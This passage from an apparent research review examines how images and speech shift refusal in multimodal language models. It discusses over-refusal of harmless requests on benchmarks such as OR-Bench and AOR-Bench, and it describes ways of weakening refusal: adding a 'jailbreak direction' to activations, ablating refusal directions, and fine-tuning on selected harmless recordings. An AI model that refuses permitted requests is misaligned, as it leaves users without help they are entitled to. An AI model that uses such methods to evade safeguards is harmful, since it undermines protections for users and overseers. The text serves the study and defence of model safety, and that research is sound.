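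| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 39.2% → 9.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 43.6% → 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 3.1% |

The newer Qwen model had little room to improve, because it seldom gave harmful answers in the first place.

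The effect depends on the direction, since subtracting a random one of the same size from LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations left the attack success rate on HADES at 84.2%. It also depends on strength, and subtracting only half of the shift lowered the rate less, to 46.2%. The team then added the jailbreak direction to the model's activations for requests it had refused. Depending on the strength, the model gave harmful answers to between 67.7% and 80.1% of these requests, compared with at most 1.6% when the team added a random direction.

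The direction seems to cover several subjects rather than one. The team computed separate directions for animal harm, financial harm, privacy violations, self-harm and violence. Each worked on the other four categories almost as well as the general direction, with average success rates within 1.8 percentage points.

Removing this part of the shift, as JRS-Rem does, worked better in LLaVA than two alternatives. Zou and colleagues designed ShiftDC to remove the push towards "safe". On HADES, with the same type of image, it lowered the success rate only from 84.9% to 72.9%. An older method, from *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), removes the whole shift. It lowered the rate to 74.5%, but the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary questions about images, fell from 32.1 to 15.3. With JRS-Rem, the MM-Vet score was 31.6.

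The comparison with ShiftDC fits the idea that the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. It isn't a fair test between the explanations, though, because Wei and colleagues chose their direction to separate refusing from answering, so it should be better at restoring refusals whatever caused them to fail. ShiftDC also did much better in ShareGPT4V-7B, where it lowered the rate from 71.7% to 26.5%.

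JRS-Rem also helped when the harm was only in the picture. In LLaVA, the success rate on HADES fell from 67.0% to 35.3%, a much smaller drop than for harmful typed words. We would expect this if LLaVA fails to recognise some pictured harm. However, the other two models in the main comparison improved about as much on pictured harm as on typed harm, so the pattern may be specific to LLaVA.

Wei and colleagues did not test whether the defence makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. MM-Vet and similar tests can't reveal this because their ordinary questions are too unlike the requests a model would refuse. The results therefore show that subtracting the shift restores refusals, but not whether it makes the model better at choosing which requests to refuse.

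### How similar are the shifts from different images?

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared how harmless images and jailbreak images shift the activations of five models, at three layers each. At a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the lowest similarity in any model or layer was 0.75. The direction of the shift therefore comes mostly from the presence of an image. In LLaVA, jailbreak images mainly pushed the activation further in that direction.

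The team also compared the shift caused by adding an image with a direction computed from typed requests that the models had refused or answered. The cosine similarity was positive at all 15 combinations of model and layer and averaged 0.35. So an image moves the activation partly along a direction related to refusal, but mostly in other directions.

Subtracting the average shift for harmless images raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests with images from 15.9% to 61.9%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. But Yin and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of the answer. When they used a language model as the judge instead, refusal rates with images were 81% to 95% across the models and layers before the subtraction, and the average gain from it shrank from 41 percentage points to 8. The effect was still specific to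 the direction.

The models already refused the test requests as plain text, so adding an image could only preserve or remove a refusal. The experiment therefore could not have shown an image making a model stricter.

### Measuring the refusal threshold

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* describes an experiment that can detect whether an image makes models refuse more or less often. The team took 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. The harmless requests, such as a question about creating a fake online persona for a prank, were phrased to sound risky. None of them mentioned an image. The team sent each request to 17 open models, once as text alone and once with a plain white image. They tested five of the models with their optional reasoning mode both on and off, which gave 22 settings in total.

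A language model judged the refusals, and the team analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Applied to refusal, the theory assumes that each request gives the model some evidence for refusing. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve for harmless requests and another of equal width, centred on a higher value, for harmful requests. The model refuses whenever the evidence is above a fixed threshold.

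Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Two numbers then describe the model:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The separation, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them. A model with a higher c refuses less. (To avoid shares of exactly 0 or 1, the team added 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. With this many requests, the correction is tiny.)

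The LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean model shows how this works. With text alone, it refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones:

d′ = 0.30 − (−0.81) = 1.11

c = −½ (0.30 − 0.81) ≈ 0.25

With the blank image, it refused 29.3% of the harmful requests and 4.8% of the harmless ones:

d′ = −0.54 − (−1.66) = 1.12

c = −½ (−0.54 − 1.66) = 1.10

The threshold rose by 0.85, while the separation hardly changed. The image had made the model less likely to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Without the results for harmless requests, it would have looked as if the image had made the model worse at detecting harm.

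### Stricter in some models, looser in others

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In the 14 settings where refusal changed clearly on both sets of requests, both rates rose or both fell. The table gives five of the larger effects.

| Setting | Change in c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Change in d′ |
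|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | −0.76 | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −0.73 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | −0.34 |
| Pixtral-12B | +0.29 | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | +0.85 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | +0.01 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | +0.95 | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | +0.36 |

A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of the answers. For all 16 shifts that were clear under both judges, the two agreed on the direction. The team did not check whether the answers to harmful requests contained anything harmful, so a fall in refusal is an upper limit on what an attacker could gain.

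If an image blurred the difference between harmful and harmless requests, d′ should fall. It fell clearly in eight settings, rose in three and did not clearly change in the other 11. Pixtral-12B is the best candidate for blurring, because it refused half as many harmful requests with the image as without it, and about the same number of harmless ones.

An unchanged d′ does not rule out a change in perception, however. If an image made every request register as safer by the same amount, both curves would move left and the refusal rates would change exactly as if the threshold had moved right, so the formulas cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. Such a shift is close to what Zou and colleagues describe, since their text-trained probe placed most requests with images on the safe side whether or not they were safe. For the same explanation to fit the ten stricter settings, images would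 have to make requests register as more dangerous there.

Other images had much the same effect as the blank one. Across the 22 settings, the shift from a single photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the blank image, and the shift from twenty different photographs correlated at 0.93. In a second experiment on 17 of the settings, the team varied the size and number of blank images. None of these changes reversed the direction of the shift in the 15 settings where it was clear.

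Longer input does not explain most of the results. The team replaced the image with neutral text with the same number of tokens. In 11 of the 15 settings, the text moved the threshold far less than the image did or moved it in the opposite direction. In the other four, which involve Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B-RL, the text moved it about as far or further, so the effect there may come from length.

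It is not known why a picture makes some models stricter and others looser. Safety training with pictures may be one cause. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that models often refuse harmless requests with images after such training. If the pictures in a model's safety examples usually come with refusals, the model could learn to treat any image as a reason to refuse. The two LLaVA models in the blank-image experiment fit this idea. Both came from VLGuard, a project on safety training for vision-language models, which added safety examples with pictures to the Mixed version's training data. The blank image made the Mixed version stricter and the Clean version looser. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and nobody has tested the idea directly by varying only the safety examples.

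### Tracing the effect to the end of the input

In 19 of the 22 settings, the image came after the typed request. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations for the words of the request were exactly the same with and without the image. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of these 19 settings.

This result limits where blurring could occur. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest harmfulness signal at the last token of the request, and an image that comes later cannot change it. The image can affect only the positions after it, including the template markers where refusal becomes readable. The model could still reassess the harm there, but the team makes no claim about whether it does.

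Next, the team left the image's tokens in the input but, at every layer, blocked all later positions from attending to them. The table gives refusal rates on harmless requests.

| Model | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
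| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking attention moved refusal back towards the text-only rate in all five models, although the change in Kimi-VL was too uncertain to count. The effect on harmful requests was larger in LLaVA-Clean, where refusal had fallen from 61.1% to 29.2% and blocking raised it to 55.0%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking attention in any third of the first 27 layers lowered refusal by 10 to 15 points, while blocking it in the last nine layers made no clear difference. The image therefore influences refusal through much of the network, before the final layers.

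MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL ended about ten points above their text-only rates. The image's tokens still shift the positions of later tokens, and the blocking itself may also disturb the model. In the LLaVA models the image comes first, so the result does not show whether the image affects how the model processes the request or only the final decision.

The team also computed a refusal direction at the last token of the input, following Zhao and colleagues, and used it to predict how much the image would change each model's refusal rate. The prediction accounted for 81% of the change in LLaVA-Clean and 56% in Qwen3-VL-8B. In MiMo-VL, the predicted fall was about twice the actual one. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA-Mixed, the reading along the refusal direction barely changed, although refusal rates rose by 19 and 15 points. Those models may use a different direction when an image is present, or the change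 may appear only once they start to answer.

Finally, the team reproduced part of the image's effect in requests that had no image. They calculated the average change that the blank image made to the last token's activation at layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding this change to 100 harmless typed requests raised the number refused from 44 to 65, while adding a random direction of the same size resulted in 39 refusals. With the image present, the model refused 81. Subtracting the change lowered this to 64, compared with 79 for a random direction.

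A single change at one token thus reproduced about half of the image's effect. This is strong evidence for the route in Qwen3-VL-8B, because the model had no picture to interpret. The test covered only harmless requests in one of the stricter models. Wei and colleagues ran partly comparable experiments on models that become looser, but they edited activations at several layers, and most of their images showed harmful content.

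Together, these results suggest that adding an image changes how readily the model refuses, rather than generally weakening its ability to detect harm, at least when the harm is in writing. They do not settle whether the image also affects the model's judgement of the request. A more direct test would be to use Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm, with the meanings of the answers reversed, but neither Wei and colleagues nor the blank-image team tried it.

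### Does refusal depend on the text or the image?

Li and colleagues conclude that whether a model refuses "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* calls this conclusion incorrect.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text, so the models' text-only refusal rates ranged from 79.2% to 99.6%. Rates that high leave little room for an increase and also hide decreases.

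Suppose an image raises a model's threshold by 0.5 without changing its separation. The refusal rate would fall from 98% to 94% for a group of requests the model usually refuses, but from 50% to 31% for a group near the boundary. Studies of the same model could therefore find that images have little effect if they test clear-cut requests and a large effect if they test borderline ones.

Both studies tested the same five models, though with different requests and judges. The table compares refusal rates with text alone and with a blank image added. For models with a reasoning mode, it uses the results with reasoning off.

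| Model | Harmful requests, Li and colleagues | Harmless requests, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% → 95.6% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% → 97.0% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 87.4% → 83.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% → 91.2% | 31.5% → 27.8% |

The direction of change matches in four of the five models, and the fifth, Qwen3-VL-32B, changed by less than two points in both. Qwen3-VL-2B's rise from 85.6% to 95.6% equals 0.64 on the z scale, close to the threshold shift of 0.73 that the blank-image team measured, even though it is much smaller in percentage points than a rise of 34. Li and colleagues noticed that this model becomes stricter with any image. They state that their conclusion applies to requests that models agree on refusing.

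In their data, images also increased refusals of ordinary, harmless questions with none of OR-Bench's alarming wording. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6.1% of these questions as text alone, 15.3% with a blank image and 37.1% with an unrelated everyday photograph. On OR-Bench, by contrast, photographs and blank images had similar effects. Perhaps the model sometimes declined because the photograph did not help with the question, which a judge could count as a refusal.

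What an image shows can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful typed requests without a picture, 85.2% with a blank picture and 76.9% with a harmful one. In about half of the cases where the harmful picture turned a refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the picture before helping. It may have treated the request as a question about the image.

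Li and colleagues are right that the words usually matter more than the image. In the blank-image experiment, Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9% of the harmful typed requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones, a gap of 72 points, while the image raised either rate by at most 16 points. But their conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because it comes from requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. OR-Bench has the opposite bias. Its harmless requests are meant to provoke mistaken refusals, so a change of 34 points on them would not carry over to everyday use. The text largely determines whether a model refuses a clear-cut request, but an empty picture can be enough to change the answer to one near the threshold.

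## Where does refusal of a spoken request come from?

A transcript captures most of what a speaker asks for, so a speech model could refuse a harmful spoken request by working out the words and then using the refusal mechanism it learned from text. The evidence suggests that adapted speech models do roughly this. Tone of voice, the speaker's age and background sounds don't appear in a transcript, and models take them into account much less reliably.

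### Measuring refusal of speech

Foo and Lee (2026) asked in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* whether refusal depends on the audio components or on the language model that receives their output. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5. All five attach an audio encoder to a text model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

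The team took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from text benchmarks and had a synthetic voice read them aloud. They paired each with a harmless request on the same subject, for example matching a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. Without this matching, a direction computed from the two sets might only represent the subject of malware.

They measured refusal from the first token of the answer, using one fixed list of words that open refusals, such as "I'm" and "Sorry", and another of words that open helpful answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". The refusal margin is

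G = log(total probability of refusal openers / total probability of helpful openers)

If the refusal openers have a total probability of 80% and the helpful ones 4%, the ratio is 20 and G is about 3. A margin below zero means a helpful opening is more likely.

Foo and Lee computed a difference-in-means direction at several layers of the language model, and another from the projector's output, averaged over each recording. They then removed one direction at a time, only at the place it came from, and measured the change in G. Removing a direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues had, would not have shown at what depth it matters. They computed the directions from ten categories of harm and tested them on the other four, so a direction that worked only for the categories it was computed from would have failed.

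### Inside the language model

The table shows how much the margin for harmful requests changed in Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers.

| Where the direction was removed | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

A change of −7.10 in G makes refusal openers about 1,200 times less likely relative to helpful ones, while a change of −0.013 makes them about 1% less likely. Removing random directions changed G by at most 0.02 anywhere.

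At layer 16, most of the effect depends on a single number, each request's value along the direction. Removing the direction there lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, and restoring only each request's original value recovered 95% of the loss. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had recovered nearly the same share in a similar test on typed requests.

Refusing a spoken request still requires information from the audio. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's entire output with zeros, the margin fell by 4.7 on the 16 recordings they tested. However, they found no direction at the projector that refusal depends on. A dangerous word may last only a fraction of a second, so averaging over a whole recording could hide its signal. The signal could also take a form that no small set of directions captures.

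The team then gave the same requests as text to the language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni and computed a direction from those activations. When the full model processed speech, removing this text direction had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. On typed requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions differ somewhat, with a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the text direction seems to contain almost all of the part that affects refusal of speech. Refusal of typed requests may also use something that the speech direction misses.

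### Readable at layer 8, used later

Foo and Lee projected activations from Qwen2.5-Omni's language model onto the direction. At every layer they tested, including layers 8 and 16, the projection ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.7% of the time. But removing the direction at layer 8 had only about one seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16. Someone who only trained probes would have judged the two layers equally good places to look for refusal.

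For example, suppose two numbers in an activation both rise when a request is harmful, but later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first number would identify harmful requests perfectly, yet deleting that number would not change the model's output.

The layer-8 signal might still matter if later layers can replace it when it is removed. To test this, the team removed each layer's own direction at layers 8 to 15 together. The margin fell by 6.01, or 85% of the layer-16 effect in the same run. Later layers could therefore be replacing the signal when only one direction is missing. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much the earlier layers contributed.

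As in text models, the layers where refusal depends on a direction may differ from those where the model computes whether to refuse. Foo and Lee don't claim that they are the same.

### How much of the effect is about harm?

The harmful requests were ordinary commands, while the harmless requests paired with them came from fixed templates. A direction computed from the two sets therefore reflects phrasing as well as harm, and the difference in phrasing probably also helped the probes reach almost perfect scores.

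When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction using naturally worded harmless requests from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. In magnitude, this was still much larger than the −0.03 at layer 8, but below the threshold of 3.55 that they had used to describe a layer as important.

As another check, Foo and Lee computed directions from pairs of harmless sets, which differ in wording but not in harm. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 in the largest of eight cases. The smaller effect that remains with natural wording is well above that average but no larger than the maximum, which makes it harder to interpret. Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked" and do not claim that it represents harmfulness.

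### When the margin moves but the answer doesn't

In all five models, removing a direction inside the language model had a far larger effect than removing one at the point where audio enters. The effect on the written answers varied much more. The last column shows the share of refusals that became harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Original G | Largest reported change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
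|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

(The figure for Qwen2.5-Omni is for layer 16, which the team used throughout. Layer 17 had a larger effect.)

The margin each model would have left explains part of the variation. Subtracting 7.69 from Ultravox's original margin leaves about 5.4, so it would still be more likely to open with a refusal. DeSTA2.5 would keep a margin of about 2. These estimates are rough because the two sets of margins come from separate runs. They also don't explain why Audio Flamingo 3 mostly did not give harmful answers, even though its margin should fall below zero. Its results are the least certain because the team computed and tested its direction on the same 41 requests.

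The margin also predicts the answer poorly when it is close to zero. In Qwen2.5-Omni, its sign matched a judgement of the whole answer 97% of the time when the margin was above 3 or below −3, but only 70% of the time after ablation. So there is good evidence that the start of a refusal depends on the language model, but less evidence about what determines the rest of the answer.

### Does the model make its own transcript?

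All of Foo and Lee's recordings were written requests read aloud. If a speech model first recovers the words, a text direction would work on speech because the model is, in effect, handling text. Foo and Lee reworded 47 requests and still found 75% of the original effect, so the result does not depend on identical wording. But the reworded requests also have transcripts, so this test does not rule out that the model recovers the words first.

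In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared speech models with cascades, which transcribe a recording and pass only the text to a language model. Each cascade used the same language model as the speech model it was compared with. Ultravox and its cascade gave nearly the same answers when sorting news stories by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the recording in the speech models' activations, and erasing the text information made performance collapse. By Foo and Lee's standard, the models used this internal transcript rather than merely containing it. Qwen2-Audio matched its cascade less closely, so the resemblance depends on the model.

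Models can develop such transcripts without being trained to transcribe. The models in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) were trained only to predict the next token, yet each spoken word could be recovered from their activations, mainly in the intermediate layers.

Together, the two studies suggest that the early layers turn sound into something close to words, and that the middle and later layers then treat a spoken request much like a typed one. This is a plausible explanation for how models refuse spoken requests, though neither study tested refusal. In DeSTA2.5 the conversion to words is explicit, because the model receives a written transcript next to the audio.

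### What harmless recordings can do to refusal

Roh and colleagues found that later training on speech can damage the refusal a model inherited from text. They fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, training only LoRA modules in the language model. Their main training set contained 6,083 spoken factual questions from speakers with 11 English accents.

They also wanted to know which harmless recordings do the most damage. They measured each recording's distance to the nearest harmful request and selected the closest quarter. They repeated this with several distance measures, including one based on the transcript's meaning and another that mainly reflects the voice and recording conditions. The selected questions did not look suspicious. For example, a question about the date of the polio vaccine was close to a request for help with hacking, according to one encoder's measure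 of distance.

The table gives the share of 520 harmful spoken requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful instructions, that drew a harmful answer.

| Training recordings | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.62% | 7.69% | 0.19% |
| Random quarter | 5.38% | 13.85% | 5.19% |
| Closest by the model's own encoder | 58.08% | 14.81% | 30.09% |
| Closest in meaning | 87.12% | 20.19% | 9.42% |
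| Closest in sound | 34.62% | 2.88% | 23.46% |

On a second benchmark of harmful requests, the rate for the version of Kimi-Audio that reached 87.12% rose only from 14.16% to 26.30%. Training Kimi-Audio on a random half of the recordings lowered its AdvBench rate to 2.88%, but training it on a random three quarters raised the rate to 32.69%. Training on harmless recordings can weaken refusal, but these results vary too much to predict precisely by how much.

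The sound of the training recordings mattered even when their words stayed the same. Adding café noise to the recordings that had produced the 87.12% rate lowered it to 0.96%, and adding traffic noise lowered it to 18.46%. Roh and colleagues suggest that the café's many voices made the recordings less like the single synthetic voice that read the harmful requests. They call this experiment exploratory.

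### Why two similar models failed differently

Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni both build on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model. To separate the effect of speech from that of further training, Roh and colleagues trained each model separately on recordings and transcripts of the same questions. When they used the quarter of the questions closest in meaning, Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 7.69% to 20.19% after training on speech but fell to 2.12% after training on text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on text raised the rate to 16.35%, compared with 9.42% after training on speech.

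Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how sound enters each model. Audio Flamingo 3 sends the encoder's output through a two-layer projector, which they say places speech far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. Training on speech therefore changes the model's behaviour in a region that its safety training barely covered. Qwen2.5-Omni, they say, passes the encoder's output directly to the language model, so speech and text are closer together and training on either can disturb refusal. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, including their earlier training. Foo and Lee tested a projector in Qwen2.5-Omni too, so the two designs may differ less than Roh and colleagues suggest.

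Readings along a refusal direction match the behaviour of Audio Flamingo 3. At layer 26, its average reading on harmful requests fell from about 186 to 34 after training on speech but stayed near its original level after training on text. The readings fit Qwen2.5-Omni less well. Its average fell from about 310 to 37 after training on speech and 42 after training on text, yet text training produced more harmful answers. Even with readings this low, the model avoided harmful answers to more than 80% of the requests. The poor fit may be partly due to the direction itself, because the original Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one of the 520 requests. The "answered" average therefore came from a single prompt and includes everything peculiar to it.

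The frozen encoders show only that the information reached the language model, which is weak support for Roh and colleagues' conclusion that the models still recognised harm. They got better evidence by adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, which reduced the AdvBench rate to between 0% and 0.58% in badly affected versions of all three models. The instruction contained no information about any particular request, so the models could probably still tell that the requests were harmful. However, the test used only harmful requests, so a model that had become more cautious about everything would also have passed.

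### Typed and spoken requests compared

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that separates harm in the words of a request from harm in the way it sounds. It tests models on the same harmful requests as typed text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background noise. These are the refusal rates in English.

| Model | Typed | Clean speech | Varied speech |
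|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

Speech did not weaken refusal much in any of these models, and Gemini-3-Pro refused more often when the request was spoken. Gemini-3-Flash also refused more jailbreak prompts as speech (47.7%) than as text (17.4%), but Kimi-Audio refused fewer (63.3% as speech, 78.0% as text).

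Wang and colleagues suggest that models are more helpful with text, giving longer and more detailed answers, and more often give short refusals to speech. Their scoring may also contribute, because they counted any informal deflection without harmful content as a refusal. A vague reply to a recording the model only half understood would therefore count as one. They did discard synthetic recordings that a transcription program could not transcribe accurately, so misunderstood speech is less likely to explain the whole difference.

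The results were much worse when the task was to protect private information. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed secrets such as account numbers and passwords in 23.9% of typed requests to repeat, format, check or save them, and in 77.7% of clean spoken ones. A model can therefore handle one kind of harmful request well in speech and another badly. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also found systematic differences between text and audio in the refusals of Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal.

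### Tone and speaker

A speaker's emotion can slightly change how a model responds to the same harmful words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that most models gave the most unsafe answers at medium emotional intensity. The unsafe rate varied far more between models than between intensities. With an angry voice, Typhoon-audio's rate was 71.0% at low intensity, 74.2% at medium and 70.2% at high. With a sad voice, Qwen2-Audio's rate stayed between 2.3% and 3.5%.

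Requests are harder to handle when the words are harmless but the speaker makes them risky. In VoxSafeBench, for example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. Wang and colleagues told every model beforehand that the speaker, tone or background might matter. They then counted how often the answer both mentioned the cue and warned, refused or redirected the speaker. In a separate test they asked the model directly about the cue, and in another they wrote the cue into the request, as in "The speaker is a child". These are Gemini-3-Pro's results.

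| Cue | Identified when asked | Addressed when heard | Addressed when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

Qwen3-Omni showed a wider gap. It identified 90.0% of the children's voices but addressed the cue in only 0.5% of its answers. Writing the cue down helped Gemini-3-Pro much less with the angry voice. The model often did not respond as the benchmark expected even when told about the anger.

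This resembles the separation between recognising harm and refusing, but a model that can identify a child's voice when asked about it directly may not detect the speaker's age while answering a question about drills. Most of the recordings were synthetic. When adults recorded some of the same scripts, average scores for the safety cues changed by about 3 points, but this check did not include children's voices.

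One reason for the gap may be that information about the voice fades as the model processes the meaning of the words. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. The probes could easily detect the speaker's age, gender and emotion in layers 0 to 6, but their accuracy dropped at layer 7 and eventually came close to chance. The meaning of the request became much easier to detect at the same layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this happens well before layers 14 to 20, where Foo and Lee found that refusal depends on the language model. By then, the tokens that represent the sound may hold little information about the speaker.

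The team averaged activations over those sound tokens, so their probes would miss information that had moved elsewhere. Kimi-Audio's result on VoxSafeBench fits their account, since it identified only 1.3% of the children's voices. Qwen3-Omni identified 90.0%, so a newer model can keep the information at least well enough to answer a question about it. Training can also restore a model's use of the information. Yang, Wang and their team trained only layers 0 to 14 on pairs of recordings with the same words but different speakers, and both models became better at adapting their answers to the speaker.

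### Background sounds

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) tested whether audio models could classify wordless recordings of sounds such as gunfire, screams and forced entry. Gemini 3 was right about 75% of the time and GPT-Audio 72%, but they scored only 57% and 45% in a separate comparison of sound recognition in the same study. These tests measure whether a model can identify a risky sound when asked to act as a safety judge, not whether it would refuse a request that came with one.

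Background sound can also make alarming words harmless. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combined 500 harmful-sounding sentences with background sound from scenes that explain them, such as a sports match, a kitchen or an emergency response. People checked a sample of the recordings and judged 95.3% of them harmless in context. Twelve models still refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the recordings.

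The study combines correct and mistaken refusals into one score, from which we can calculate how often each model refused the same sentences without the background.

| Model | Speech alone | Speech with background |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-Audio | 41.6% | 42.8% |

The background made almost no difference for GPT-Audio. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio appear to do much better, but they may not have understood the scenes. Any added noise could make speech harder to follow or shift a model's refusal threshold, as blank images do in some vision-language models. Adding unrelated background sounds to the same sentences would test whether noise alone explains the results.

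A written description of the scene reduced over-refusal in all 12 models, which suggests that they had not made full use of the sound. Prompting GPT-Audio to consider the scene and the speaker's intent before deciding lowered its over-refusal rate from 43% to 18%. Steering three open models away from refusal also reduced over-refusal, but the models then refused fewer of the harmful requests.

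## Does training on mixed input from the start close the gap?

In an adapted model, refusal has to carry over from typed requests to inputs that its original safety training didn't include. A model that learns from text and pictures together might avoid this problem. If it represents a picture of a weapon much as it represents a sentence about one, text safety examples should also teach it to refuse harmful pictures.

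*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) offers some support for this hope. It proposes that models place inputs with similar meanings near one another, even when the inputs are in different languages or one is text and the other is an image. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar activations. However, its evidence for images and sound comes from LLaVA and SALMONN, both adapted models. Models can therefore develop some shared representations without mixed training from the start, but these have not been enough to make adapted models refuse harmful pictures reliably.

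### What counts as natively multimodal

The clearest examples of a fused design are Chameleon and Emu3, which learn from words and image codes together. Other models, such as Gemma 4 in An and colleagues' survey, also train on text and images jointly but take in pictures as continuous vectors. A model sold as "omni" may belong to neither group. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, accepts text, images, sound and video but is an adapted model.

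Researchers disagree about which models count as native and which as adapted. Li and colleagues call Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 adapted because each adds an image encoder to a trained text model. An and colleagues call all three native because the encoder's features enter a jointly trained model. For safety, the order of training probably matters more than whether a model is called native or adapted.

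### Why a shared vocabulary is not enough

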